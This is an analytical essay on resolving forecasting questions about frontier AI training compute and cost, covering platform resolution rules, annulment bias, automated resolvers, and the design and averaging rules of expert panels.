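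The threshold is ten times the estimate for Grok 4. In a discussion on Manifold, the question's creator agreed with a trader that such a run seemed unlikely in 2026. If the compute of the largest run grew 4.6 times a year from Grok 4's release, it would reach about 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP by the start of 2027, so a run of this size would be roughly on trend. An Epoch AI estimate for such a run is much less likely than the run itself, because few of the year's large models have one.

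A similar question, Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, can resolve Yes only if a credible source states that the run took place in China and gives a valid calculation of its size. If nobody publishes such a report before 2027, the question resolves No, even if the run took place.

One automated trader bet against Yes partly for this reason, arguing that Chinese runs are often opaque and that Chinese developers increasingly train in Singapore and Malaysia, where a run wouldn't count. The market's 73% is therefore a forecast that a run will happen and that someone will publish a calculation for it. The chance of the run alone should be higher, unless traders expect false reports to go unchallenged.

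| Question | No figure for the model | Sources disagree | A figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 10^27 FLOP | Wait, with experts only if Epoch AI stops estimating | Developer's statement decides | Void if an earlier model qualifies, otherwise no rule |
| Manifold, $1 billion | No rule, presumably No | No rule | No rule |
| Manifold, Epoch AI estimate above 5 × 10^27 | No | Creator's judgement | Creator's judgement |
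| Manifold, 10^26 FLOP in China | No | Consensus of credible sources, otherwise ambiguous | No if a credible source debunks the report |

### How Metaculus resolved questions on cost and compute

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), which opened in June 2023, asks for a separate answer in millions of dollars for each of several years. By the end of 2024, Metaculus had declared an answer of $178 million for one year, almost certainly 2023. The forecasters appear to have done well, with a median of $128 million and the middle half of their distribution running from $60 million to $214 million.

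That verdict depends on the accounting method, which can't be identified from the number alone. For GPT-4, released that year, neither the $40 million nor the $80 million estimate for the final run is close to $178 million. The $140–190 million estimate for its whole development includes that figure, but an estimate for another model, made by another method, might too. If Metaculus had used $40 million, the answer would have fallen below the forecasters' lower quartile, and the same forecasts would look far too high.

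The answers to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* are easier to date. Metaculus lists 31,700 (2.7 × 10^24 FLOP) for one date and 321,000 (2.8 × 10^25 FLOP) for another. The smaller figure is about 10% above PaLM's training compute, so it probably belongs to a date between PaLM's publication in April 2022 and GPT-4's release in March 2023.

The larger figure is a third above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and just over half its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. The date is therefore probably between the dates of those two models, unless Metaculus relied on different estimates.

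Metaculus earlier gave the final result as 13,500, next to a forecast with a median of 17,000. It has also shown 321,000 next to the same forecast, with the same scores. If 321,000 were a correction, the scores would have changed, because it is nineteen times the median, whereas 13,500 is close to it. The most likely explanation is that the forecast belongs to an earlier date and the site paired it with the wrong result. Anyone who took 321,000 as the result of that forecast would conclude that the forecasters had missed badly.

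A question about the maximum compute ever used includes secret runs, which a resolver can't observe. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) avoids this problem by asking about estimates, but it needs a rule for replacing the estimator because it stays open until 2123.

### An estimate just below the threshold

Suppose the largest model has an estimate of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of three each way, and the question asks whether it took at least 10^27. The range runs from 2.7 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^27. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is

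σ = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668

because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The threshold is ln(10 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.668 = 0.334 standard deviations above the estimate, and 37% of the curve lies beyond that point. A rule that uses the point estimate nevertheless gives a plain No.

A resolver could instead resolve the question at 37%, as the betting site Polymarket has done with some of its unclear yes/no questions. The resolver could then score forecasts by averaging the Brier scores for Yes and No, weighted 37% and 63%. The table compares this with a plain No and with annulment.

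| Forecast | Resolved No | Resolved at 37% | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.34 | no score |
| 37% | 0.14 | 0.23 | no score |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.42 | no score |

The point-estimate rule favours the forecaster who said 5%, even though the run had more than a one in three chance of having crossed the threshold. Under this rule, forecasters are in effect predicting the estimate. A forecaster who knew that the run had taken 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP should report only 61% before the estimate appears, because an estimate with this margin of error would fall below 10^27 in 39% of cases.

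The distortion grows when a question covers every model. If three models each have an estimate of 8 × 10^26 and their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one really passed 10^27, but the rule still resolves the question No. Epoch AI's errors probably share causes, which would put the chance between 37% and 75%.

Resolving at a probability gives the best score to the forecaster who said 37%, but the resolver has to supply that probability. Epoch AI publishes an estimate and a label, and the resolver assumes the bell curve. The same estimate would give 44% with a "Likely" label and 46% with a "Speculative" one. A resolver who knows something about the developer's data centres might reasonably choose a different number, and forecasters would then have to guess how the resolver reasons.

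A resolver who annuls a question whenever the 90% range includes the threshold would do so often, because the rule covers every estimate between 3.3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. At the usual growth of 4.6 times a year, the largest run takes about seventeen months to pass through that band. A question that closed during those months would almost certainly be annulled, just when people most want an answer.

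For most platforms, the point estimate is the best of the three, provided the title states that the question is about an estimate. Resolving at a probability makes sense if the criteria specify the calculation in advance.

### Which version of an estimate counts

Epoch AI's revisions can change which model is listed as the largest. Among models from the first half of 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had the highest estimate in the mid-2025 list, but a year later OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had overtaken it. A question asking which company had trained the largest model of those six months would have resolved to xAI or OpenAI depending on when the resolver checked the list.

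A fixed snapshot takes the value on a stated day and ignores later changes. Forecasters get their scores promptly and the resolution can't be reopened, but early mistakes become permanent. Using the latest value allows for better evidence, but the answer is never quite final. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates and warns that the values for recent months, which a question about the newest model depends on, may change.

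A sensible compromise is to read the value on a fixed day some months after the question closes. Three months would give Epoch AI time to add a new model, though it might not have been long enough for the correction to the GPT-4.5 data. The resolver should save a copy of the data that day.

RAND's criteria have no such day. Its administrators could declare Yes as soon as an estimate reaches 10^27, and they would have no instructions if the estimate were cut to 8 × 10^26 a month later. But an upward revision can change the answer to Yes at any time before the question resolves. Errors in the estimates are therefore more likely to produce a false Yes than a false No for models with estimates near the threshold.

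Definitions can change as well as numbers. In May 2025, Epoch AI clarified which models its "frontier model" marker covers. In July, it extended its documentation from notable models to every machine learning model it records. A question that relied on the marker, or on "models in Epoch AI's documentation", could have changed meaning even though its wording stayed the same.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which concerns Epoch AI's measure of general capability, resolves using the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method. If the scores have come to mean something different, the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Compute questions could use the same rules in case Epoch AI changes how it treats post-training.

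### What annulment does to a track record

Accuracy figures leave out unresolved questions. Prieto (2023) analysed forecasts on AI progress that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. He judged accuracy on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some forecasts were for dates more than six years ahead, so some of the other questions may still have been open. Omitting a question because it is still open does less harm than omitting it because the facts are unclear.

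Annulling questions that depend on an estimate close to a threshold can make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Suppose 70 of 100 questions have clear answers and 30 depend on such an estimate. If forecasters would average a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05 on the clear questions and 0.25 on the close ones, their true average would be 0.11. If the resolver annuls the close ones, the published average is 0.05, less than half the true figure.

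Annulment can also reverse a ranking. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether a different secret run crossed a threshold, and 40 of the runs did. Developers confirm 20 of the 40, and the resolver annuls the other 80 questions for lack of evidence.

| Forecast on every question | Score on the 20 resolved questions | Score if all 100 answers were known |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
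| 90% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The overconfident forecaster wins easily because every scored question resolved as Yes. Scored questions about real secret runs also skew toward Yes if the resolver requires firm evidence, because such evidence is rarely available for a No.

In January 2025, Metaculus annulled a question of roughly this kind, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024). It asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The combined forecast stood at 90%. The likely reason for the annulment is that President Trump revoked the order requiring companies to report such models that same month.

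If the question had stayed open and the government had said nothing, it would have resolved No and the combined forecast would have scored 0.81. Because the question was annulled, the confident forecasters avoided that score. Anyone who had stayed at 40% because a new president might scrap the reporting rule also got no credit, even though that was arguably the best forecast. Platforms could make such losses visible by publishing their annulment rate and the last forecast on each annulled question alongside their accuracy.

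### How often missing data breaks a question

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the few measurements of resolution errors. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other agents removed questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, leaving 1,499, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

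In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro separately resolved each question. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system had made four mistakes: one false Yes, one false No, and two questions that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources had never published the required figure for the other two.

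From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% range 1.6% to 9.8%) and say that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (1.1% to 8.4%). They compare the annulment rate favourably with about 8% for Metaculus, although their range includes 8%. The comparison is also unfair to Metaculus, because the automated system's questions ran for less than three months, while many on Metaculus run for years and give sources much longer to disappear.

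If the expert's 3% annulment rate held for the whole set, about 45 questions needed annulment, but the system annulled five. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed its source. On a question about training compute, an agent that did this would accept a repeated rumour as the answer.

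The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it properly required searching a database, but the Gemini agents found no news of such additions and got the answer wrong. It is also difficult to establish that a secret training run has not happened, and there is no database to search.

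Bosse and colleagues also found that the models differed in how they handled web pages that change. For a question about grants listed during a fixed period, Opus 4.5 sometimes retrieved archived copies of the page from that period. Gemini 3 Pro used the current page, which had a "last updated" date inside the period, and resolved the question from that. An automated resolver reading Epoch AI's database could make the same mistake.

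None of the study's twelve topics was AI, and the filters had removed questions that looked hard to resolve. Missing data will spoil more than 3 or 4% of questions about frontier training runs.

### Strict wording and the resolver's discretion

Strict criteria can be clear and still fail to measure what the question's writers want to know. One question in the original Good Judgment forecasting competition was about a violent confrontation in the South China Sea. Its writers were interested in Chinese military aggression, but the criteria required only a fatal incident between countries, so a Chinese fisherman's stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer decided the answer. For training runs, the strictest rule would use the highest number in Epoch AI's compute column on a stated day, regardless of what had happened to the database. This would make the resolver's decision predictable,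 but the number used could be a data-entry error.

Question writers can try to list every contingency. They might say that if Epoch AI gives a range, the resolver will use its geometric mean, and that if the database closes, the resolver will use the last published copy. The list can never be complete, so it needs a simple final rule for whatever the writers failed to foresee.

A question that leaves two readings open is worse than one that specifies either. In one question, forecasters predicted how many COVID-19 cases Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021. Testing was so limited that the two totals were far apart, and forecasters spent part of their effort guessing which one the resolver would choose. A question about "reported or estimated" training compute would lead to the same guessing.

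The prediction market Augur lets people bet that a question has no valid answer. Forecasters on a question about training compute could likewise give 30% to Yes, 45% to No and 25% to "no accepted source has a figure". This would show readers how much of the doubt was about AI and how much was about disclosure. Few platforms offer this option, and more should offer it for questions about secret quantities.

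A resolver with discretion can follow the intent of a question, but the outcome then depends on that person's diligence. In the Manifold market on AI in 2026, the creator insisted that ChatGPT's free users still had access to the older model GPT-4o, then realised he was looking at a paid account. He resolved the question about free access as No. A trader argued that it should be annulled because a model that wasn't free at the start of the year couldn't "remain" free, but the creator disagreed. Both positions were reasonable, and the criteria didn't settle which was right.

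*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, reflects the same trade-off. Fewer of its questions suit Metaculus, which wants explicit and rigorous wording, than suit Manifold, which accepts almost any wording. Many of the questions rely on a "resolution council" to make a subjective judgement.

A resolver can use rougher estimates when a question's wording tolerates error. For example, the collection defines a "leading lab" as one that has, within the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at that time. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three would rarely change which companies qualify.

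A contest in which Metaculus took part combined strict wording with outside judgement. One of its questions asked whether the Democrats would have a majority in the US Senate after the 2020 elections, which the criteria defined as at least 51 seats. The Democrats won 50 and controlled the chamber through the vice president's vote. Metaculus's administrators followed the written criteria and did not count this as a majority. For disputed cases, the contest's rules required the organisers to consult at least three independent people without telling them who the forecasters were or what the organisers hoped to show.

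## Expert panels that decide the answer

When no document settles a question, its writers can let a panel of experts decide. RAND does this only as a last resort, but some question writers have planned on a panel from the start. Panels can have different jobs. One might forecast in 2026 how large the biggest training run of 2030 will be. Another might meet after the deadline to interpret the criteria, for instance by deciding whether "training run" includes a teacher model. A third might estimate how many operations a secret run took.

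A forecasting panel makes predictions that a resolver later scores. A panel that interprets a question's criteria or estimates an unpublished figure is itself a resolver, so its decisions affect everyone else's score. Panelists who interpret the criteria need an agreed account of the facts, and they can settle most disagreements by a vote. Estimating a figure requires evidence about chips, dates and electricity, and a rule for combining the panelists' numbers. With secret training runs, the same people usually have to do both, because they can't estimate the size of a run until they agree on which stages belong to it.

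### Question 46 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and specialists in AI, other dangerous technologies, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better.

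Question 46 was about how much money "will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment". Participants gave separate forecasts for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an analysis she wrote with the institute, that the criteria include unreleased models. If there is no authoritative source, "the question will be resolved by a panel of experts". That sentence leaves open who chooses the experts, how they should calculate the cost and what happens if they disagree.

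*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. The superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million. Only 14 to 19 experts answered the questions in that analysis, and just five to seven of them specialised in AI.

The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Their 95th percentile for that year was only about $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, which means doubling in under ten months.

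Most of the lower forecasts started from recent costs and added a modest multiplier. One team thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, and thought GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. The higher forecasts worked backwards from company budgets and from the cost of projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Starting too low was only part of the problem, because a forecaster who began with $10 million in October 2022 and applied the historical growth rate would have reached about $67 million by the end of 2024, almost twice the superforecasters' median.

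OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Epoch AI estimates that the model took about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and its early estimate of the cost was $50 million. Hadshar points out that if the cost estimate is right, the superforecasters' $35 million forecast for 2024 was already too low when they made it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, allowed for secret runs in her 2020 report on AI timelines, guessing that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. The same multiplier would have raised the superforecasters' median to between $70 million and $280 million. Hadshar found that the tournament's forecasters didn't highlight this possibility, and it was unclear whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misunderstood the criteria.

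Secrecy came up in the tournament as an argument for lower forecasts, because the most expensive experiments might never become public. This looks like a mistake, since unreleased models count and a panel could estimate their cost. But the argument makes sense if the forecaster expects the panel to ignore runs it can't see. A clause saying how the panel should treat secret runs would have removed the doubt.

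### What a panel could have declared for 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, mentions "other AI progress indicators" among the subjects of those questions. These could include the 2024 part of question 46, but the summary gives no value for it and doesn't mention a panel.

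A panel could have defended very different answers. The table uses cost estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 by the end of 2024 but hadn't released it.

| What the panel counts | Cost | Multiple of superforecasters' median | Multiple of experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, lost hardware value and electricity | $40 million | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, cloud rental | $80 million | 2.3 | 1.3 |
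| GPT-4.5, cloud rental | $390 million | 11 | 6.5 |

GPT-4 may not have been the most expensive released model, since Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more compute, but the answers in the table vary widely even without Gemini. If the first row is correct, the superforecasters were almost exactly right and more accurate than the experts. The figure in the last row is far above both groups' forecasts and more than five times the superforecasters' 95th percentile. That row fits the criteria best because the criteria include unreleased models, but a panel that met in January 2025 would have had trouble reaching that answer because there was still little evidence about GPT-4.5.

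The 2030 forecasts will be easier to judge. Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is already above what the superforecasters expected for 2050, so a panel in 2030 could be wrong about the cost by a large factor and still judge most of the forecasts correctly.

### A council that estimates the largest run

Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2023 collection of draft AI questions that relies on a "resolution council". One of the collection's top-rated questions asks for the council's "best estimate of the number of FLOPs used in the largest training run" at seven dates from January 2024 to January 2050. A simpler question in the collection, about how large the largest model will be, doesn't use the council and has a lower rating.

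As long as the council meets, its question will get an answer even if data are missing. The council's estimate is the answer, even if it is poor, so forecasters are predicting the council's opinion as well as the size of the run. The collection advises them to think about the number of doublings instead of the absolute amount. For example, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the size of the largest known run doubled about 4.6 times between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

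The council has harder questions to resolve elsewhere in the collection. For one of them, it would estimate how much the Chinese government will have spent on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The collection notes that China probably won't disclose the amount and that its economy mixes state and private spending. It lists that question as possibly too hard to resolve, and the question about the largest training run as suitable for a forecasting tournament. This seems right, because a training run takes place at one or a few sites over some months, whereas sixteen years of government spending would pass through many budgets.

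Expert panels depend on finding people who will do the work, as acknowledged in the collection. An expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on each. If five council members each spend four hours on a training run, the total is 20 hours, about ninety times as long. That is practical for a few important questions but not for a platform with thousands.

### Councils on Metaculus

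On Metaculus, a Resolution Council is an individual or group named in a question's resolution criteria to resolve it. Metaculus reserves councils for questions that could be among the top 1% on the platform by impact, and uses them to make ambiguous resolutions less likely. The council picks the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member isn't available, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

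A council has authority because the question's writers named it in advance, whether or not anyone later disputes the answer. On ordinary questions, administrators can clarify the wording while the question is open, replace a source that has stopped working with an equivalent, and correct a wrong resolution. A complaint about a flaw in the criteria needs stronger evidence if nobody mentioned the flaw while the question was open.

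For the same training run, the council in Open Philanthropy's collection would supply the number itself. A Metaculus council would mainly interpret the criteria, and would have to make an estimate only if they required a fact that nobody had published. Metaculus's description of its councils doesn't include a procedure for making estimates, choosing members or explaining decisions. That may be fine for a question about whether a treaty has entered into force, because anyone can compare the decision with the text, but for a secret training run readers would be relying on the members' reputations.

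Businesses use a similar arrangement called expert determination, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let one or more experts decide it, according to *What is Expert Determination?*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization. Forecasters likewise accept a council's decision by taking part in a question that has one. But the model's developer has agreed to nothing and has no duty to hand over its records, so a forecasting platform that copies the procedure can't count on getting the evidence that makes it work in business.

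### Choosing the members

Evidence from the tournament gives only modest support for relying on specialists, such as leading experts in AI hardware, to serve on a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

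Specialists had an advantage over superforecasters on AI in the tournament. Across three language model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. Estimating a finished run is more like accounting than forecasting, so knowledge of chips and data centres should matter more than it did in the tournament. A sensible panel of five might have three people with that knowledge and two with good records of judging probabilities.

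Nobody on the panel should have forecast or bet on the question, and members should disclose any jobs, shares or contracts that connect them with a developer. It would be better for Epoch AI's staff to present their evidence and answer questions than to serve as members, although they would be natural candidates. The panel will rely heavily on their estimates anyway, so giving two of them seats on a panel of five would count the same analysis several times.

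Panels have more trouble when one member has inside knowledge. Suppose four outsiders estimate a run at 3, 5, 6 and 10 × 10^26 FLOP, and a former employee who has seen the records says 1.2 × 10^27. The median is 6 × 10^26, half the figure given by the only person who knew the answer. If the panel defers to the former employee instead, it can't justify its answer in public.

The chair can sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer and ask only whether the run passed the threshold. A yes or no reveals much less than the figure would, and the panel can publish that the developer confirmed the answer. If the developer refuses, the panel should rely on public evidence and exclude anyone with inside knowledge that it couldn't explain publicly. Excluding insiders loses some accuracy, but forecasters would find it hard to trust an answer they can't check, especially if they had bet money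 on it.

### Independent estimates and discussion

Panel members should write down their first estimates before discussing them. Averaging the estimates helps because some people guess too high and others too low, but early discussion can make everyone err in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of many forecasts in the tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

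Averaging helps less when the members' errors are correlated. If every member has a 90% error factor of 3, the geometric mean of five estimates has an error factor of about 1.6 with independent errors and 2.3 with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would only reduce the error factor to about 2.2. A small panel that uses different methods can therefore be more accurate than a large one that reads the same leaks. One member could start from satellite images and another from securities filings.

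The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is the best-known procedure for combining independent work with discussion. Each member sends the chair an estimate, a range and the reasons for them. The chair circulates these without names, and the members revise their estimates in private. After two or three rounds, the panel usually takes the median of the final estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons let a member with a good argument persuade the rest.

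Rowe and Wright reviewed the experimental evidence on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that simply held a meeting, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures, so the evidence favours having some structure, but not Delphi in particular.

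Discussion can also make estimates worse. On question 46, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The actual figure was probably higher than either group's median, so the experts probably moved in the wrong direction. The tournament wasn't an anonymous Delphi exercise, and one question isn't enough to establish what discussion usually does. Still, this result is a reason to publish a panel's first-round estimates next to its final ones.

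Another tournament question, on the price of computing power, shows how shared evidence can mislead a group. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters used faulty data. Many of them relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question's background text, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available. Because an error in a panel's shared documents would affect every member, the chair should check them before the first round, and members should be free to bring their own.

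### Weighting members by their record

Instead of counting every member equally, a panel can give more weight to those who do well on test questions. In the classical model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke devised, each member gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of quantities whose true values the organiser knows. For a well-calibrated member, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest figure. The method measures the gap between these expected shares, p, and the observed shares, s, over N questions:

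D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated member would get a value of D at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when a member's ranges are narrower. Each member's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that members whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

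The table shows two members who each answer ten test questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Member A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Member B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Member B's ranges are too narrow and miss the true value six times out of ten. Even if B's information score is three times as high as member A's, A gets more than 99% of their combined weight. The classical model therefore gives overconfident members very little weight, and one member can determine almost all of the panel's answer.

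The World Health Organization used performance-based expert elicitation to estimate how much disease comes from different foods. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes how 72 experts served on 134 panels. The panels averaged 13 members, so each expert sat on about 24 of them. Weighting the experts equally gave acceptable accuracy but wide ranges. Weighting them by performance narrowed the ranges without losing that accuracy.

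Colson and Cooke tested the approach more broadly in 2017, using 33 earlier studies. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and judged the results on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness. Equal weights were better calibrated on the questions held back, so the gain came from the performance-weighted ranges being about twice as informative. Cooke was assessing his own method, but 26 out of 33 is unlikely to be luck.

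Good test questions for a panel on training compute are scarce, because members will already know the published figures for models such as Llama 3.1. The organiser needs to ask about figures that are about to be published, such as the total of Anthropic's computing commitments in the week before the company published it. Ten or fifteen such questions would show which members give realistic ranges. But most would concern spending, or smaller models from more open companies, and members who do well on those might not do well on a secret frontier run. Until better test questions exist, it is safer to weight all members' answers equally.

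### How the averaging rule decides the answer

Suppose five panel members estimate that a training run used 3, 5, 6, 10 and 40 × 10^26 FLOP, and the question is whether it used at least 10^27 FLOP.

| Rule | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 × 10^26 | No |
| Geometric mean | 8.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.28 × 10^27 | Yes |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates. The same estimates could produce opposite answers depending on which rule the chair used to combine them. If the criteria don't specify a rule, a chair who has seen the estimates can choose the outcome.

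The arithmetic mean is a poor way to combine estimates of training compute, because errors in these estimates multiply. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3 may be three times the true value or a third of it, and the high estimates raise the mean more than the low ones reduce it. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 90% of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the true value, the arithmetic mean is about 25% too high on average. If 90% fall within a factor of 10 instead, the mean is on average 2.7 times the true value.

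A single member can also control the arithmetic mean. If the other four estimates stay fixed, the fifth only has to reach 2.6 × 10^27 to change the answer to Yes. With the geometric mean, it would have to reach 1.1 × 10^28. With the median, no fifth estimate could change the answer to Yes, because the median would stay between 5 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26.

The median gives up some precision for this protection. If all the members are honest and their errors follow the bell curve, the median of five estimates is only about as precise as the geometric mean of three or four. The median can also hide an outlier that is right. The member who said 40 × 10^26, for example, may have found a second data centre that the others missed. Written reasons and a second round deal with this better than a different average would, because the others can look at the evidence and revise their own figures. For a question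 with money or reputations at stake, the median of the final round is the best default. A panel whose members have nothing to gain could use the geometric mean.

The panel can also report how sure it is. If each of the five estimates has an error factor of 3, the members' probabilities that the run reached 10^27 range from 4% to 98% and average 38%. Readers who saw only a No would not know how much the members disagreed. Even when the criteria require a yes or no, the panel can publish the 38% to show how close the decision was.

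### Whether a panel knows more than the forecasters

The main objection to such panels is that outside experts have no more access to a developer's records than the forecasters do. The collection for Open Philanthropy raises this objection to its own council when discussing a question about the risk of extinction from a training run much larger than GPT-4's. It says that the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters" and that having it resolve this question would somewhat defeat the point.

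The objection is very strong for questions about risk, because a council looking back at a run that caused no harm still couldn't observe how large the risk had been. It is weaker for training compute, because a finished run used a definite number of operations and more evidence about it emerges over time. Forecasters in October 2022 didn't know how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, but by the following year researchers had published estimates. A panel that meets after the deadline can use satellite images, filings and interviews that didn't exist when most people made their forecasts.

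Organisers can also give a panel paid time, a checked set of documents and a fixed procedure, which few forecasters have. When the panel meets also matters a good deal. A panel that met in mid-2025 and relied on Epoch AI's old figure for GPT-4.5 would probably have been wrong by a factor of six, even if it ran its discussions well. Waiting a year would have helped more than any method of weighting the members' views.

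None of this gives the panel an advantage over someone who forecasts on the last day with the same documents, but a resolver's estimate only has to be accurate enough to tell good forecasts from bad ones. For question 46, an estimate of $390 million with an 80% range of $205 million to $751 million shows that both groups forecast too low and the experts were closer. With the same margin of error, a panel couldn't tell whether a run it estimated at 8 × 10^26 FLOP had passed 10^27.

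Panels are better suited to estimating a number than to deciding whether it exceeds a threshold near its likely value. In both cases the panel should publish its sources, its members' anonymous estimates from each round and its reasons for including or leaving out particular stages of training. Forecasters could then see whether the panel had found evidence they lacked or had only averaged guesses based on the same information. If a developer later disclosed the true figure, readers could also see which members and methods had come closest, and the next panel could be tested on a question with a known answer.

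## Forecasting what a panel will say

Intersubjective resolution means deciding a question by what a stated group of people says, whether or not anyone can check the fact. If the question is whether a developer has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, forecasters have to predict whether most of the panel will say so, rather than what happened in a data centre. The panel's answer depends on what its members believe on a certain day, including any mistaken beliefs. If the panel meets years from now, the answer also depends on who is still a member.

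Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p. They think the panel would say Yes with probability a if the event happened and with probability b if it didn't. Their forecast of the panel should then be

chance that the panel says Yes = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a panel is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happened, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely should forecast a 74% chance that the panel will say it happened. Someone who thinks it is 10% likely should forecast 18%. These forecasts match the forecasters' beliefs about the event only if the panel never errs or its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

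### The LEAP panel and its scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. At least 1 of the 3 was completed by each of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Each survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. The institute pays experts about $167 a survey, or $2,000 for a full year.

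The experts who took part differed somewhat from those the institute had invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

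In one first-wave question, forecasters predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the "rapid" one, no human freelancer can outperform it, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or less.

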